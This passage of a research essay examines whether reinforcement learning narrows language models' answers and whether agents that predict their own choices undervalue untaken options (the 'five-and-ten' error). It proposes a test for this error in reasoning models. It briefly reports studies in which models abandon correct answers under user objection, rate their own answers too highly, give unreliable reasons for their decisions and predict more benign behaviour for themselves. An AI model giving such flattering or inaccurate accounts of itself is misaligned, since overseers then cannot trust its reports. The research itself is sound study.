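*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained models kept their advantage at every k. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand. On one benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right. They also found the same pattern in programming, where guesses hardly ever pass the tests. They checked few problems by hand, so lucky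 guesses may still explain part of the gap in mathematics, but they don't easily explain the programming results.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that after training, more questions had lost a correct solution than gained one. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), the losses come mainly from problems whose correct answers were unlikely to begin with. When a problem has two correct answers, updates favour the one that was already more likely.

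d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested this directly on problems with several correct solutions that a program can tell apart, such as different ways to colour a graph. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using three algorithms on five kinds of problem. In 14 of the 15 combinations, two correct answers to the same problem were more likely to be the same solution after training than before. In the most extreme case, the number of programming problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 out of 128 to as few as 22.

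The cause is a feedback loop. A solution that is slightly more common gets sampled more often, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes even more common. As a solution becomes rare, the expected update in its favour shrinks towards zero.

Much larger models give similarly uniform answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs eight times each and got all 1,024 colourings right, but averaged only 1.16 different colourings per graph. Since d'Aliberti and colleagues had no version of this model from before its training, they can't attribute the uniformity to reinforcement learning. Ordinary training on examples can also make answers more uniform. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that language models trained on good moves in small board games often lost more variety than their gain in accuracy required.

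These results are weaker evidence that a policy can get stuck on the five dollars than they may seem. Every correct solution in the graph problems earns the same reward, so a model that always gives the same one loses nothing, like someone who always takes the left of two ten-dollar bills. The trained model can't solve some problems that the base model could, which is a real loss, but it also gets more problems right on its first attempt, which is what the training rewards.

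### Can training find answers the model never gave?

If training could only make existing answers more or less common, a model that never took the ten would never learn to take it. Some researchers hold roughly this view. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as selecting among options the model already has. It reports that training makes its useful corrections at only a few points in the text, and finds the same pattern for three algorithms.

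Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) disagree in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at various stages. Applying it directly to the base model improved success both on the first attempt and over 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning reduced success over 32 attempts only when they had first trained the model on worked solutions. They conclude that this earlier training is what narrows the model's range of answers.

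That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started directly from base models in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. The two groups used different models and different numbers of attempts. Yue and colleagues often saw the base model take the lead only after tens or hundreds of attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, so the base model might still have taken the lead with more attempts.

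The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). Its model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying replacement rules. The model's original training included only single replacements. On harder problems, a solution made of single steps was too long for the space the model had, so it needed valid shortcuts that combined several steps. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included no problems that hard.

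The result also held for Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty where step-by-step solutions were too long, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. The version it started from rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts.

This seems to conflict with Qu's finding that two models learned nothing without an initial success. The results probably differ because 60% of the training problems in the letter task were short enough to solve one step at a time. The model earned rewards on these, became better at single steps, and only later began to combine them. Qu's training problems all required a combination, so the Qwen models had nothing easier to build on.

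For the learner with two separate estimates, taking the five can never change the estimate of the ten. But a network uses the same weights to produce all its answers, so rewards for one answer can make a related answer more likely before the model has ever given it. A model that has learned from other choices that larger bills are worth more might take the ten the first time it sees one, though this depends on its training including suitable related problems.

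Researchers have tried several ways to get models to produce the missing answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can learn the most from problems that give it no reward, and proposes training on a curriculum. Other methods reward exploration. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes bonuses for final answers that the model has rarely given, and *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding an exploration term kept GRPO from eliminating variety and improved accuracy.

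d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally, however rarely the model now produces them. This made their models both more accurate and more varied. In the case of the two bills, a single try of the ten would be enough for the model to keep practising it, but the method can't supply that first try.

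## What happens when a learner predicts its own actions along with the world?

The simple learners in the last section failed condition 1 because nothing in them represented which action they would take. But some systems do predict actions. A language model trained on records of someone using a computer learns to predict the person's next command the same way it predicts what the screen will show. When such a model starts issuing commands itself, it has a prediction of its own behaviour.

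### Two ways to model an action

A decoupled agent has a model that takes actions as inputs. You supply an action, and the model returns probabilities for what the agent will observe next. It has no probabilities for the action itself. A joint model treats actions and observations as one sequence and predicts both:

$$P(a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots) = P(a_1)\,P(o_1 \mid a_1)\,P(a_2 \mid a_1, o_1)\cdots$$

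With a joint model, an action can be evidence about the world as well as a way of changing it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which is a means of procrastinating and may also be evidence of bad air in the room. They represent such links by a hidden state s that influences both the action and the observation. Evidential and causal decision theory then differ in one factor:

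$$\text{evidential: } \sum_s P(o \mid s, a)\,P(s \mid a) \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } \sum_s P(o \mid s, a)\,P(s)$$

The evidential agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state on the action it is considering. The causal agent doesn't.

One example is a version of the smoking lesion problem in which a parasite makes people unwell and fond of cats. The agent can pet a kitten, which is pleasant and harmless. Suppose 20% of people have the parasite, and 80% of infected people but only 20% of the others would pet the kitten. Someone who pets it then has a 50% chance of being infected, compared with about 6% for someone who doesn't. The evidential agent therefore refuses to pet the kitten, though it gains nothing by refusing.

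This meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. The correlation between petting and infection is part of the problem's description and would hold whatever the agent did, so the agent's refusal does not sustain it.

When an agent acts many times, evidential decision theory splits into two versions. An action-evidential agent updates only on its next action, while a policy-evidential agent updates on everything it plans to do. Suppose the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The action-evidential agent pays, but the policy-evidential agent reasons that it would refuse any kitten it met, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and stays at home. This resembles the five-and-ten problem because the agent's knowledge of its own behaviour lowers the value it assigns to paying the doctor, and by staying at home it never gets the test result. It is not the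 same problem, because the knowledge concerns a later choice about kittens.

Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a probability above zero, because the agent can't condition on an action with zero probability. The agent's actual policy is deterministic, so they accept that the model won't match it.

### An ideal predictor that includes its own actions

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines whether an agent learns less well when it has to predict itself too. It studies a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no computer could run. AIXI combines the predictions of a vast class of possible environments, including every computable one, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then plans the actions with the highest expected reward under this mixture.

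AIXI's model takes actions as inputs, but in a variant called joint AIXI, each hypothesis predicts the whole history, including the agent's actions. A hypothesis can therefore gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if its predictions about the environment are no better than those of other hypotheses.

In the test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never fully learns this rule. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. Ordinary AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number, because one of its hypotheses is the copying environment.

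The mixture's probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1, because the history might end. Rescaling them at every step to add up to 1 lets the mixture learn every deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever the actions. Since rescaling is enough, the original mixture's mistake must be that it keeps reserving some probability for the history ending, not that it keeps predicting the wrong digit. Wyeth and Hutter think the learning result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but that question is open.

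The failure also requires action sequences that no program can generate, which the proof treats as chosen by an adversary. Joint AIXI isn't computable either, so it might produce such a sequence, but Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would.

Both results concern predictions about actions that the agent takes, so they have little bearing on the two bills. If joint AIXI took the five every day, the rescaled mixture would learn that the five pays five dollars, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the mixture's forecast for the ten would improve. The failure in the copying environment also involves no neglected action, so it doesn't meet conditions 3 and 4.

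### Beliefs about a universe that contains the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from a team at Google, discusses untaken actions more prominently. It studies "embedded Bayesian agents", which hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent's policy along with everything else. Such an agent evaluates an action by conditioning on it, as in the action-evidential theory, and after acting it updates on both the action and the result.

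The main attraction of such a learner is that it can cooperate with similar agents. Suppose two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but each gives this some prior probability. Their moves always match, so each gradually becomes more confident that the other is a copy. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating becomes the better choice once an agent thinks this is more likely than not. The agents may therefore defect for a while and then cooperate forever. The prior they need depends on how likely they think an unrelated player is to answer endless defection with endless defection. If that chance is 25%, the prior probability of a copy must exceed 20%, or both agents will defect forever.

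Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents that plan optimally converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if they give some prior weight to the actual universe and some probability to every possible history. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the agents' beliefs about actions nobody takes can be wrong, but here each agent also has beliefs about its own behaviour.

If the agents know the payoffs, they can be wrong only about how others would respond. When they must also learn the payoffs, almost nothing constrains their beliefs about actions they don't take. As a result, for any environment and any deterministic policies, including "always take the five", there are beliefs that make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues call this a triviality result.

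They prove the same for decoupled agents, so an agent doesn't have to predict itself to get stuck this way. A decoupled agent may believe that the ten is worthless. That belief is about the world, not the agent, as with the learner whose estimate for the ten started at 0, so it fails conditions 1 and 2.

An embedded agent can get stuck for another reason. It may believe that departing from its usual policy would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as a "self-fulfilling trap", because the agent never departs from the policy and so never finds out. They don't work through a case with two bills, but one is easy to build. Suppose an agent faces the bills every day, cares only about that day's money, and considers three universes with these invented figures:

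| Universe | Prior probability | How often the agent takes the ten | What the ten pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 89% | Never | 10 |
| Bad | 10% | 1% of days | 0 |
| Good | 1% | 1% of days | 10 |

The five always pays 5. Before conditioning on its choice, the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the ten pays 10, so the ten is worth 9 on average. But the agent evaluates the ten by conditioning on taking it, which rules out the actual universe because the agent never takes the ten there. Of the two remaining universes, the bad one is ten times as likely as the good one, so the expected value of the ten is 10/11, or about 0.91, and the agent takes the five.

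Taking the five is slightly more likely in the actual universe than in the others, so the agent becomes surer every day that it lives in the actual one. After 1,000 days it is more than 99.999% sure that it lives in a universe where the ten pays 10. But the agent's choices were equally likely in the bad universe and the good one, so the bad one is still ten times as likely as the good one, and the agent still values the ten at 0.91.

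This agent meets all four conditions. Its beliefs about its own behaviour lower its estimate for taking the ten from 9 to 0.91. It would have taken the ten if the estimate had stayed at 9, and because it doesn't take it, the estimate never changes. The agent proves nothing, and its failure doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. This is a version of the cosmic-ray story in which the agent's beliefs are fully specified. It is also a cleaner case than Garrabrant's market, where a rich trader caused the low estimate.

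However, I chose the prior to produce the failure. Likewise, the triviality result shows that harmful beliefs exist, but not that a sensible prior would contain them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favouring simple universes always links the agent's policy to its environment, but this link can raise or lower the value of an untaken action.

### Would the agent ever try the ten?

An agent that cared about the future might take the ten just to see what it pays. In the example, this costs about 4.09 on average on the first day. There is a 1 in 11 chance that the ten pays 10, in which case the agent gains an extra 5 on every later day. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if more than nine days remain after the first.

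This doesn't help if the feared outcome is bad enough. Suppose in the bad universe, once the agent has taken the ten, neither bill ever pays anything again. Trying the ten brings an average of 0.91 a day from then on, compared with 5 for leaving it alone, so even a very patient agent never tries it. Meulemans and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this kind of curiosity often fails to overcome beliefs about catastrophe. Forced exploration can overcome such beliefs, but they warn that an agent that explores at random may permanently disable itself.

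They also present uncertainty about one's own policy as a substitute for logical counterfactuals. Because the agent isn't sure which algorithm it is running, it doesn't have to suppose that its algorithm returns something it does not return. This resembles Taylor's proposal that taking the other action would mean having had different source code. The substitute works best while the agent is unsure. As the agent learns what it does, the value it assigns to taking the ten depends increasingly on whatever small doubt remains, as in the table.

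In an exact equilibrium, the agent is certain of its action, so probabilities conditional on any other action are undefined. Meulemans and colleagues define them by taking a limit of models in which every action has positive probability. For the two bills, these could be models in which the agent takes the ten with probability ε, where ε shrinks to zero. The ten is then worth 10 in the limit if the agent gets 10 whenever it takes the ten, and 0 if it gets nothing. Both limits agree with everything an agent that always takes the five will ever observe.

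Their second type of equilibrium uses shared standards instead of private beliefs. For this type, they supply the missing values from outside, as a distribution over the universes that the designer or nature allows. Functional decision theory gets the same kind of help from a graph drawn in advance.

### Mistaking one's own guess for an expert's knowledge

Researchers had already found a related problem in sequence models, which learn from examples to continue a sequence. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that learns from an expert and then acts in the expert's place. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, but the model sees only which box the expert opens and what comes out.

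By watching the expert, the model correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it then assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, although the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and illustrate it with an imagined fast-food assistant that takes its own statement about cheeseburgers as evidence of what is on the menu.

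In this one-shot version, the model overrates whichever box it considers and underrates neither, so condition 2 fails. But Ortega and colleagues note that the problem also arises when the expert and the boxes are less reliable, and if the choice is repeated, the delusion can turn into something closer to the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the good box gives a prize on 80% of openings and the bad box on 20%, and the expert opens the good one 90% of the time. Box 2 is the good one, but the model happens to open box 1 and gets a frog. If it keeps opening box 1 and getting frogs, its belief that box 1 is the good one develops as follows:

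| Frogs from box 1 so far | If the model counts its own choices as evidence | If it counts only the results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 20% |
| 2 | 84% | 6% |
| 3 | 92% | 2% |

An expert would be nine times as likely to open box 1 when it is the good box as when it isn't, so each time the model opens box 1, it multiplies the odds in favour of that box by nine. Finding a frog there divides the odds by only four, so the model's confidence in box 1 rises even after a bad result.

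If the model always makes the choice to which it assigns the highest probability for an expert, it will open box 1 forever. Conditions 2, 3 and 4 then hold, because its past choices lower its estimate of box 2, the lower estimate keeps it from opening box 2, and so it never observes what box 2 would have given. Condition 1 also holds if information about choices the model has already made counts. If the model instead samples its choices, it will occasionally open box 2, and a single prize from it would divide the odds in favour of box 1 by 36.

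### Treating actions as interventions

Ortega and colleagues propose to fix this by treating the model's own actions as interventions and only the observations as evidence, which gives the right-hand column of the table. They show that the model can do this by guessing the hidden fact at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and then acting as the expert would if the guess were true. The model updates on the result and guesses again. This is Thompson sampling, an established method of exploration, and under broad conditions it leads to the expert's policy.

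The cure requires knowing the causal structure, because if the model's choice determined where the prize went, choosing box 1 would be a good reason to expect the prize there. The cure is unnecessary if the model can observe what the expert knew, or if its observations reveal the task.

Meulemans and colleagues don't treat their own agents' actions as interventions, because an agent that ignores what its choice reveals will defect against its copy. The two papers' recommendations needn't conflict. An expert's choice carries information about the prize that the model's random choice lacks, so a model that treats the two alike infers something false. An agent's choice does carry information about what its copy will do. A joint model that accurately describes the agent now acting would account for both facts. The three-universe example shows that this still isn't enough for actions the agent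 never takes, because there is no behaviour for the description to match.

### Asking for a high score

Return-conditioned policies are another way to get actions from a sequence model. Each training record includes the total reward, or return. The user then specifies a high return, and the model produces the actions that usually accompanied it in training.

Ortega and colleagues explain why specifying a high return fails in general. The return depends partly on hidden facts, such as whether the player was lucky. When the user specifies a high return, the model predicts as if those facts were favourable, but the request doesn't change them.

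Suppose a player can take a five-dollar bill or a lottery ticket that pays 20 dollars one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The ticket pays 2 dollars on average. If the records contain 1,000 plays of each kind, about 100 plays end with 20 dollars, and the player took the ticket in all of them. A model asked for a return of 20 dollars will therefore always take the ticket, even though those returns were due to luck, and will earn an average of 2 dollars per play instead of 5.

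This is the reverse of the five-and-ten error, because the model overrates an uncertain option. The misleading information is also about the return, not the model's choice, so conditions 1 and 2 both fail. The choice between the two bills involves no luck, and a model asked for 10 dollars takes the ten as long as its records include someone doing so. If everyone in the records took the five, the model has no examples of a 10-dollar return, and its choice depends on how it generalises.

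### How close is the parallel with language models?

Meulemans and colleagues argue that their agents are a useful idealisation of systems built on foundation models, the large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt. Both predict actions and observations in one sequence. This similarity is also one of their reasons for using evidential decision theory, since such networks estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

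The researchers acknowledge that their agents differ from neural networks. The agents start with beliefs about every computable universe and update them exactly over one uninterrupted lifetime. A network learns by many small adjustments from separate batches of text, then adapts to whatever is in its current context. Its hypotheses probably don't include the actual universe, so the convergence theorems wouldn't apply to it, and nobody knows how much of the theory still holds for approximations.

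An embedded agent conditions on each action and takes the one with the best forecast. According to Meulemans and colleagues, developers of language-model agents usually treat the predictive model instead as a starting point for a policy, which they then train with ordinary reinforcement learning. Such a policy can produce an action without forecasting the results of the alternatives. The three-universe trap requires such a forecast, so it would apply most directly to a system that uses a joint model to plan. The error in the box example requires only a model that imitates experts who knew more than it does. Reinforcement learning should weaken that error because it rewards the model for the results of its own choices.

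## Do reasoning language models make this kind of mistake?

A reasoning language model writes out its working before it answers, so it can comment on its own choice while it is still making it. Suppose a model has to book one of two flights for a user. Its working might contain any of these sentences:

- "I will probably book flight A." Here the model predicts its own choice.
- "I would have booked flight B if it had been 50 dollars cheaper." Here it describes what it would do if the input were different.
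- "Flight B would get the user there late." Here it judges what an option would bring if it took it.

The model can be wrong about any of these, but it makes the five-and-ten mistake only if predicting its own choice causes it to misjudge the other option. For example, it might reason, "I'm going to book flight A, and I choose flights sensibly, so something must be wrong with flight B." If flight B is better and the model books flight A for this reason, all four conditions hold.

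Researchers have studied these abilities separately, but no published experiment appears to test a language model for the whole mistake. The closest results come from experiments that show a model an answer it has already given.

### Can a model predict its own choice?

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It predicted itself better than a second, stronger model trained on the same facts about it. When they changed the first model's behaviour by further training, its predictions of itself changed to match, though the new training data didn't describe the new behaviour. They concluded that the model uses information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

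Other researchers explain the result differently. A model might work out internally what it would answer and then report some property of that answer, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls self-simulation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses work by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict other models better the more similar the two are. On this view, a model predicts itself well only because no other model is as similar to it.

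This dispute matters a good deal for claims about introspection, but less for the five-and-ten problem, because condition 1 doesn't depend on where a model gets information about its own choice. The information can come from self-simulation or from a general belief about what AI systems tend to choose.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without training them to predict themselves. In one task, a model faced an ethical dilemma with two possible actions. The researchers let it reason at length ten times and recorded which action it favoured. Separately, they had it predict its eventual choice and make an immediate choice, both without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate choices were. So a model may have some information about what its reasoning will conclude before it writes any of it down.

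Across four tasks, models also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. Chance alone would produce a difference like this about 2% of the time. This is moderate evidence from a benchmark of 796 items, and Song and colleagues' explanation could also account for it.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, got a much less favourable result. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine existing evaluations. One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, for each of many school and university subjects. The model then has to predict these rates. Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

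| What the predictions are based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, with the model asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The model's own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The exact test questions, with the model asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions, with the model asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, with other models asked about themselves | 0.35 |

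The models' predictions were no worse when they were asked about AI agents in general than when they were asked about themselves, which suggests that they have no special knowledge of themselves. The three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were no more accurate about themselves than the smaller ones.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of prediction. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates over many situations, including long tasks where the model saw only the opening. Naphade and colleagues asked about a single response to a prompt the model could see, which is closer to a choice between two bills. A reasoning model also has an easier source of information, because once it has written "I'll take the five" in its working, it can read that sentence while it considers the ten.

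### Does a model know what would change its answer?

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested the second ability on seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. In one task, a model reads a person's age and education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The researchers then ask it to change those details so that it would predict the opposite. They give the model the changed details in a fresh conversation to check whether its prediction changes.

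With no further instructions, the models succeeded 97% of the time on this task, but mostly by making needlessly large changes. In a similar task about house prices, o3 had to change cheaper houses so that it would value them at more than $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such a large change shows little about what the model's decision depends on.

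When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, success on the income task fell to 36%. The models usually changed too little. Mayne and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Unstable predictions.** They reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed changes failed under every wording.
- **Trouble measuring the size of a change.** The reasoning models could pick the smallest of four changes at least 98% of the time, but still failed the task.
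- **No attempt at self-prediction.** In 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own response. It wrote as if some other model would make the prediction.

Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own responses raised its success on house prices from only 21.4% to 23.3%. All seven models are now old, but the more capable ones did not do noticeably better than the others, so it isn't clear that newer models would do better.

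Failing this test is different from making the five-and-ten mistake. In the test, a model has to say how it would act if the world were different, while an agent choosing between two bills has to work out what each action would lead to in the world as it is. A model could do very badly on the test and still know that taking the ten would get it ten dollars.

The result does cast doubt on the reasons a model gives for a choice. If a model says it rejected flight B because the flight arrives late, it implies that it would have booked flight B if the flight had arrived on time. Mayne and colleagues found that models' claims of this kind are unreliable.

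### What do Newcomb-like questions test?

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a set of questions that tests how well language models reason about problems like Newcomb's, and which decision theory they agree with. More capable models were more likely to take one box. In informal tests in early 2026, the leading models took one box in Newcomb's problem but chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. They therefore seem to treat a choice as evidence about a prediction but not about a disease.

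Training can change these attitudes. In one experiment, researchers trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. The training scored each sampled answer against the other samples. Against the same opponents, defecting always scores one point more than cooperating, so training favoured defection even though a group of cooperators would have done better. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is the correct theory.

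Neither answer to such a question is a five-and-ten mistake. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which consequences of a choice count, but both would take $10 over $5.

One answer by Claude Opus 4.7 comes closer. Emery Cooper reviewed the model's answers to these questions that departed from evidential decision theory and found one that resembles a version of the smoking lesion problem. In that version, the agent can already tell from its urge to smoke whether it has the lesion, so smoking gives it no further evidence. Evidential and functional decision theory both recommend smoking, but the model chose the equivalent of not smoking. This looks like the error of treating an action as bad news, but condition 4 fails, as it did for the agent that refused to pet the kitten.

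A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy leaves more room for the mistake, because the model can predict the copy by predicting itself. In a sample from the start of Kimi's training, the model noted that defecting has a higher payoff whatever the copy does. It inferred that the copy would reason identically and defect, so cooperating would bring −1. It had used a prediction of its own choice to lower its estimate of the value of cooperating. But it already had a reason to defect before it made that prediction, so the low estimate wasn't needed and condition 3 fails. A causal decision theorist would also say that −1 is the correct value if the copy defects. The model eventually switched to cooperating.

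*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) contains two samples that illustrate sound and unsound uses of such a prediction. In both, the model learns that the other player's decision-making is 60% similar to its own. In one, it infers a 60% chance that the other player will make the same choice as it does, whichever choice that is, and a 40% chance that the other player will defect. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and defecting 1, so cooperating is better. In the other sample, the model decides that defecting is better, infers that a similar player will decide the same, and defects. It considers what the similarity implies only for the choice it has already settled on. Reasoning this way could produce a five-and-ten mistake, though here too the model had another reason to defect.

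### What happens when a model sees its own earlier answer?

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt could also include advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy. A language model in such an experiment remembers only the text in its prompt, so the researchers could erase the first choice completely, which they could not do with a person.

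The main experiments used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The table shows how often it changed its answer, averaged over the different kinds of advice:

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, with all the facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| The prompt attributes the first answer to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

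The last row is the most important. The same kind of information had no detectable effect when it supposedly came from another model, so the model wasn't simply treating any earlier answer as a clue.

The model also wasn't just copying the visible answer. In a very easy task, picking the even number from a pair, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the replaced answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own.

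Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21. The two options' scores added up to 1, so the other option's score fell by the same amount. The model had no good reason for this change, because it still had the information its first answer was based on. Its confidence was almost exactly right when the researchers hid the answer and gave no advice, but much too high when the answer was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to visible answers more than to hidden ones.

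So information about the model's own choice made the other option look worse, which the self-prediction studies don't show. Conditions 1 and 2 hold if an earlier choice counts as information about what the model does. It is unclear whether condition 3 holds, because Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probability that the model would write "a" or "b" as its final answer. A higher score for "a" could mean that the model now rated "b" less likely to be correct, or only that it was more likely to repeat its earlier choice. The same number measures both the judgement and the choice, so it can't show that one caused the other.

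The model could also be corrected, unlike Program A. When the adviser disagreed with it, it changed a visible answer 39.2% of the time and a hidden one 85.0% of the time.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured confidence separately from choice. They took exam questions with four possible answers, presented each answer as either the model's own or the user's, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. All six models gave higher ratings to answers presented as their own, by an average of 0.16 to 0.27 depending on how the researchers asked. Because they tested all four answers to each question, including the wrong ones, the difference can't be due to a model's real answers being better than a user's.

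But they asked only about the answer they had just presented. A model that overrates its own answer doesn't necessarily underrate the others, especially when it rates each answer separately. To test condition 2, they would have had to present one answer as the model's own and then ask about a different one.

### A test that would count

A direct test could combine these two designs. The options should be harder to compare than two bills, because a model can read the value of a bill off the bill. They could be two supply contracts with fees and discounts buried in the text, where the researchers know what each contract would really pay. The test would go as follows:

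1. In a fresh conversation, ask the model to estimate the value of each contract in dollars. Ask it to choose in some runs without first stating any values, since it might otherwise choose whatever agrees with the numbers it has just written.
2. In other conversations, first tell the model that it is going to choose the first contract. In half of these runs, name the second contract instead, and decide at random which to name.
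3. In a third set of conversations, make the same statement about another model that is equally capable and has read the same contracts.
4. Compare the estimates and the final choices.

The third step is needed because someone's choice can be real evidence, as in the earlier example of the $1 and $100 bills. But the choice of another model with the same ability and information is just as good evidence as the model's own. If the model lowers its estimate of the contract that won't be chosen by more when the choice is its own, the quality of the evidence can't explain the difference.

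A variant would ask the model to predict its own choice instead of telling it what it will choose. This is more natural, but the model may predict that it will choose the first contract because it has already noticed a flaw in the second. Random statements about its choice avoid this problem, though the model may not believe them. The researchers should therefore also ask the model how likely it is to choose each contract. If the statement doesn't change its answer, the test hasn't supplied the information that condition 1 requires, and finding no effect would mean little.

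Suppose that without any statement the model values the first contract at 50 dollars and the second at 60, and both estimates are correct. The researchers then tell it that it will choose the first. These are some possible results, with invented figures:

| Value of first contract | Value of second contract | Final choice | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | Second | No mistake |
| 50 | 40 | First | A five-and-ten mistake, if the drop is smaller when the choice is another model's |
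| 70 | 60 | First | The model overrates its own choice but doesn't underrate the alternative, so condition 2 fails |
| 50 | 55 | Second | The model underrates the second contract but still chooses it, so condition 3 fails |
| 50 | 60 | First | The model sticks to the stated choice for some other reason, so condition 3 fails |

The second row would still leave some doubt about whether the low estimate caused the choice, because the statement might lower the estimate and separately push the model towards the first contract. The researchers could test this by correcting the estimate, telling the model that the second contract pays 60 dollars. If the model then switched to the second contract, the low estimate was probably why it had chosen the first. If it still chose the first, there was another reason for the choice.

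Condition 4 requires repeated choices in which the model sees only what its chosen contract paid. If the model makes a five-and-ten mistake, its estimate for the second contract would stay at 40 dollars in every round. Forcing it to try the second contract once would then show whether experience can correct the estimate, as it does for simple learners that otherwise never try the ten.

The options should also be morally neutral. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predict less harmful behaviour when a question is about themselves than when it is about AI agents in general. The difference averaged 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 in their evaluations. If one contract involved cheating a customer, this bias could explain a difference between the model's own choice and another model's.

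Failing to find the mistake in a few easy tasks would be weak evidence that models don't make it, because a model that can recalculate both values doesn't need to guess what its choice implies about them. The evidence would be stronger if models believed the statement about their choice, found the contracts hard to value, and still didn't lower their estimate of the one they expected to reject.

### Why the written reasoning may not show the cause

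A sentence such as "I'm going to choose the first contract, so there must be something wrong with the second" in a model's written reasoning would be a good reason to run the test, but not a substitute for it. The model may already have settled on the first contract when it wrote the sentence, in which case the sentence would justify the choice rather than cause it. The model might also underrate the second contract because it expects to choose the first, and never write that down.

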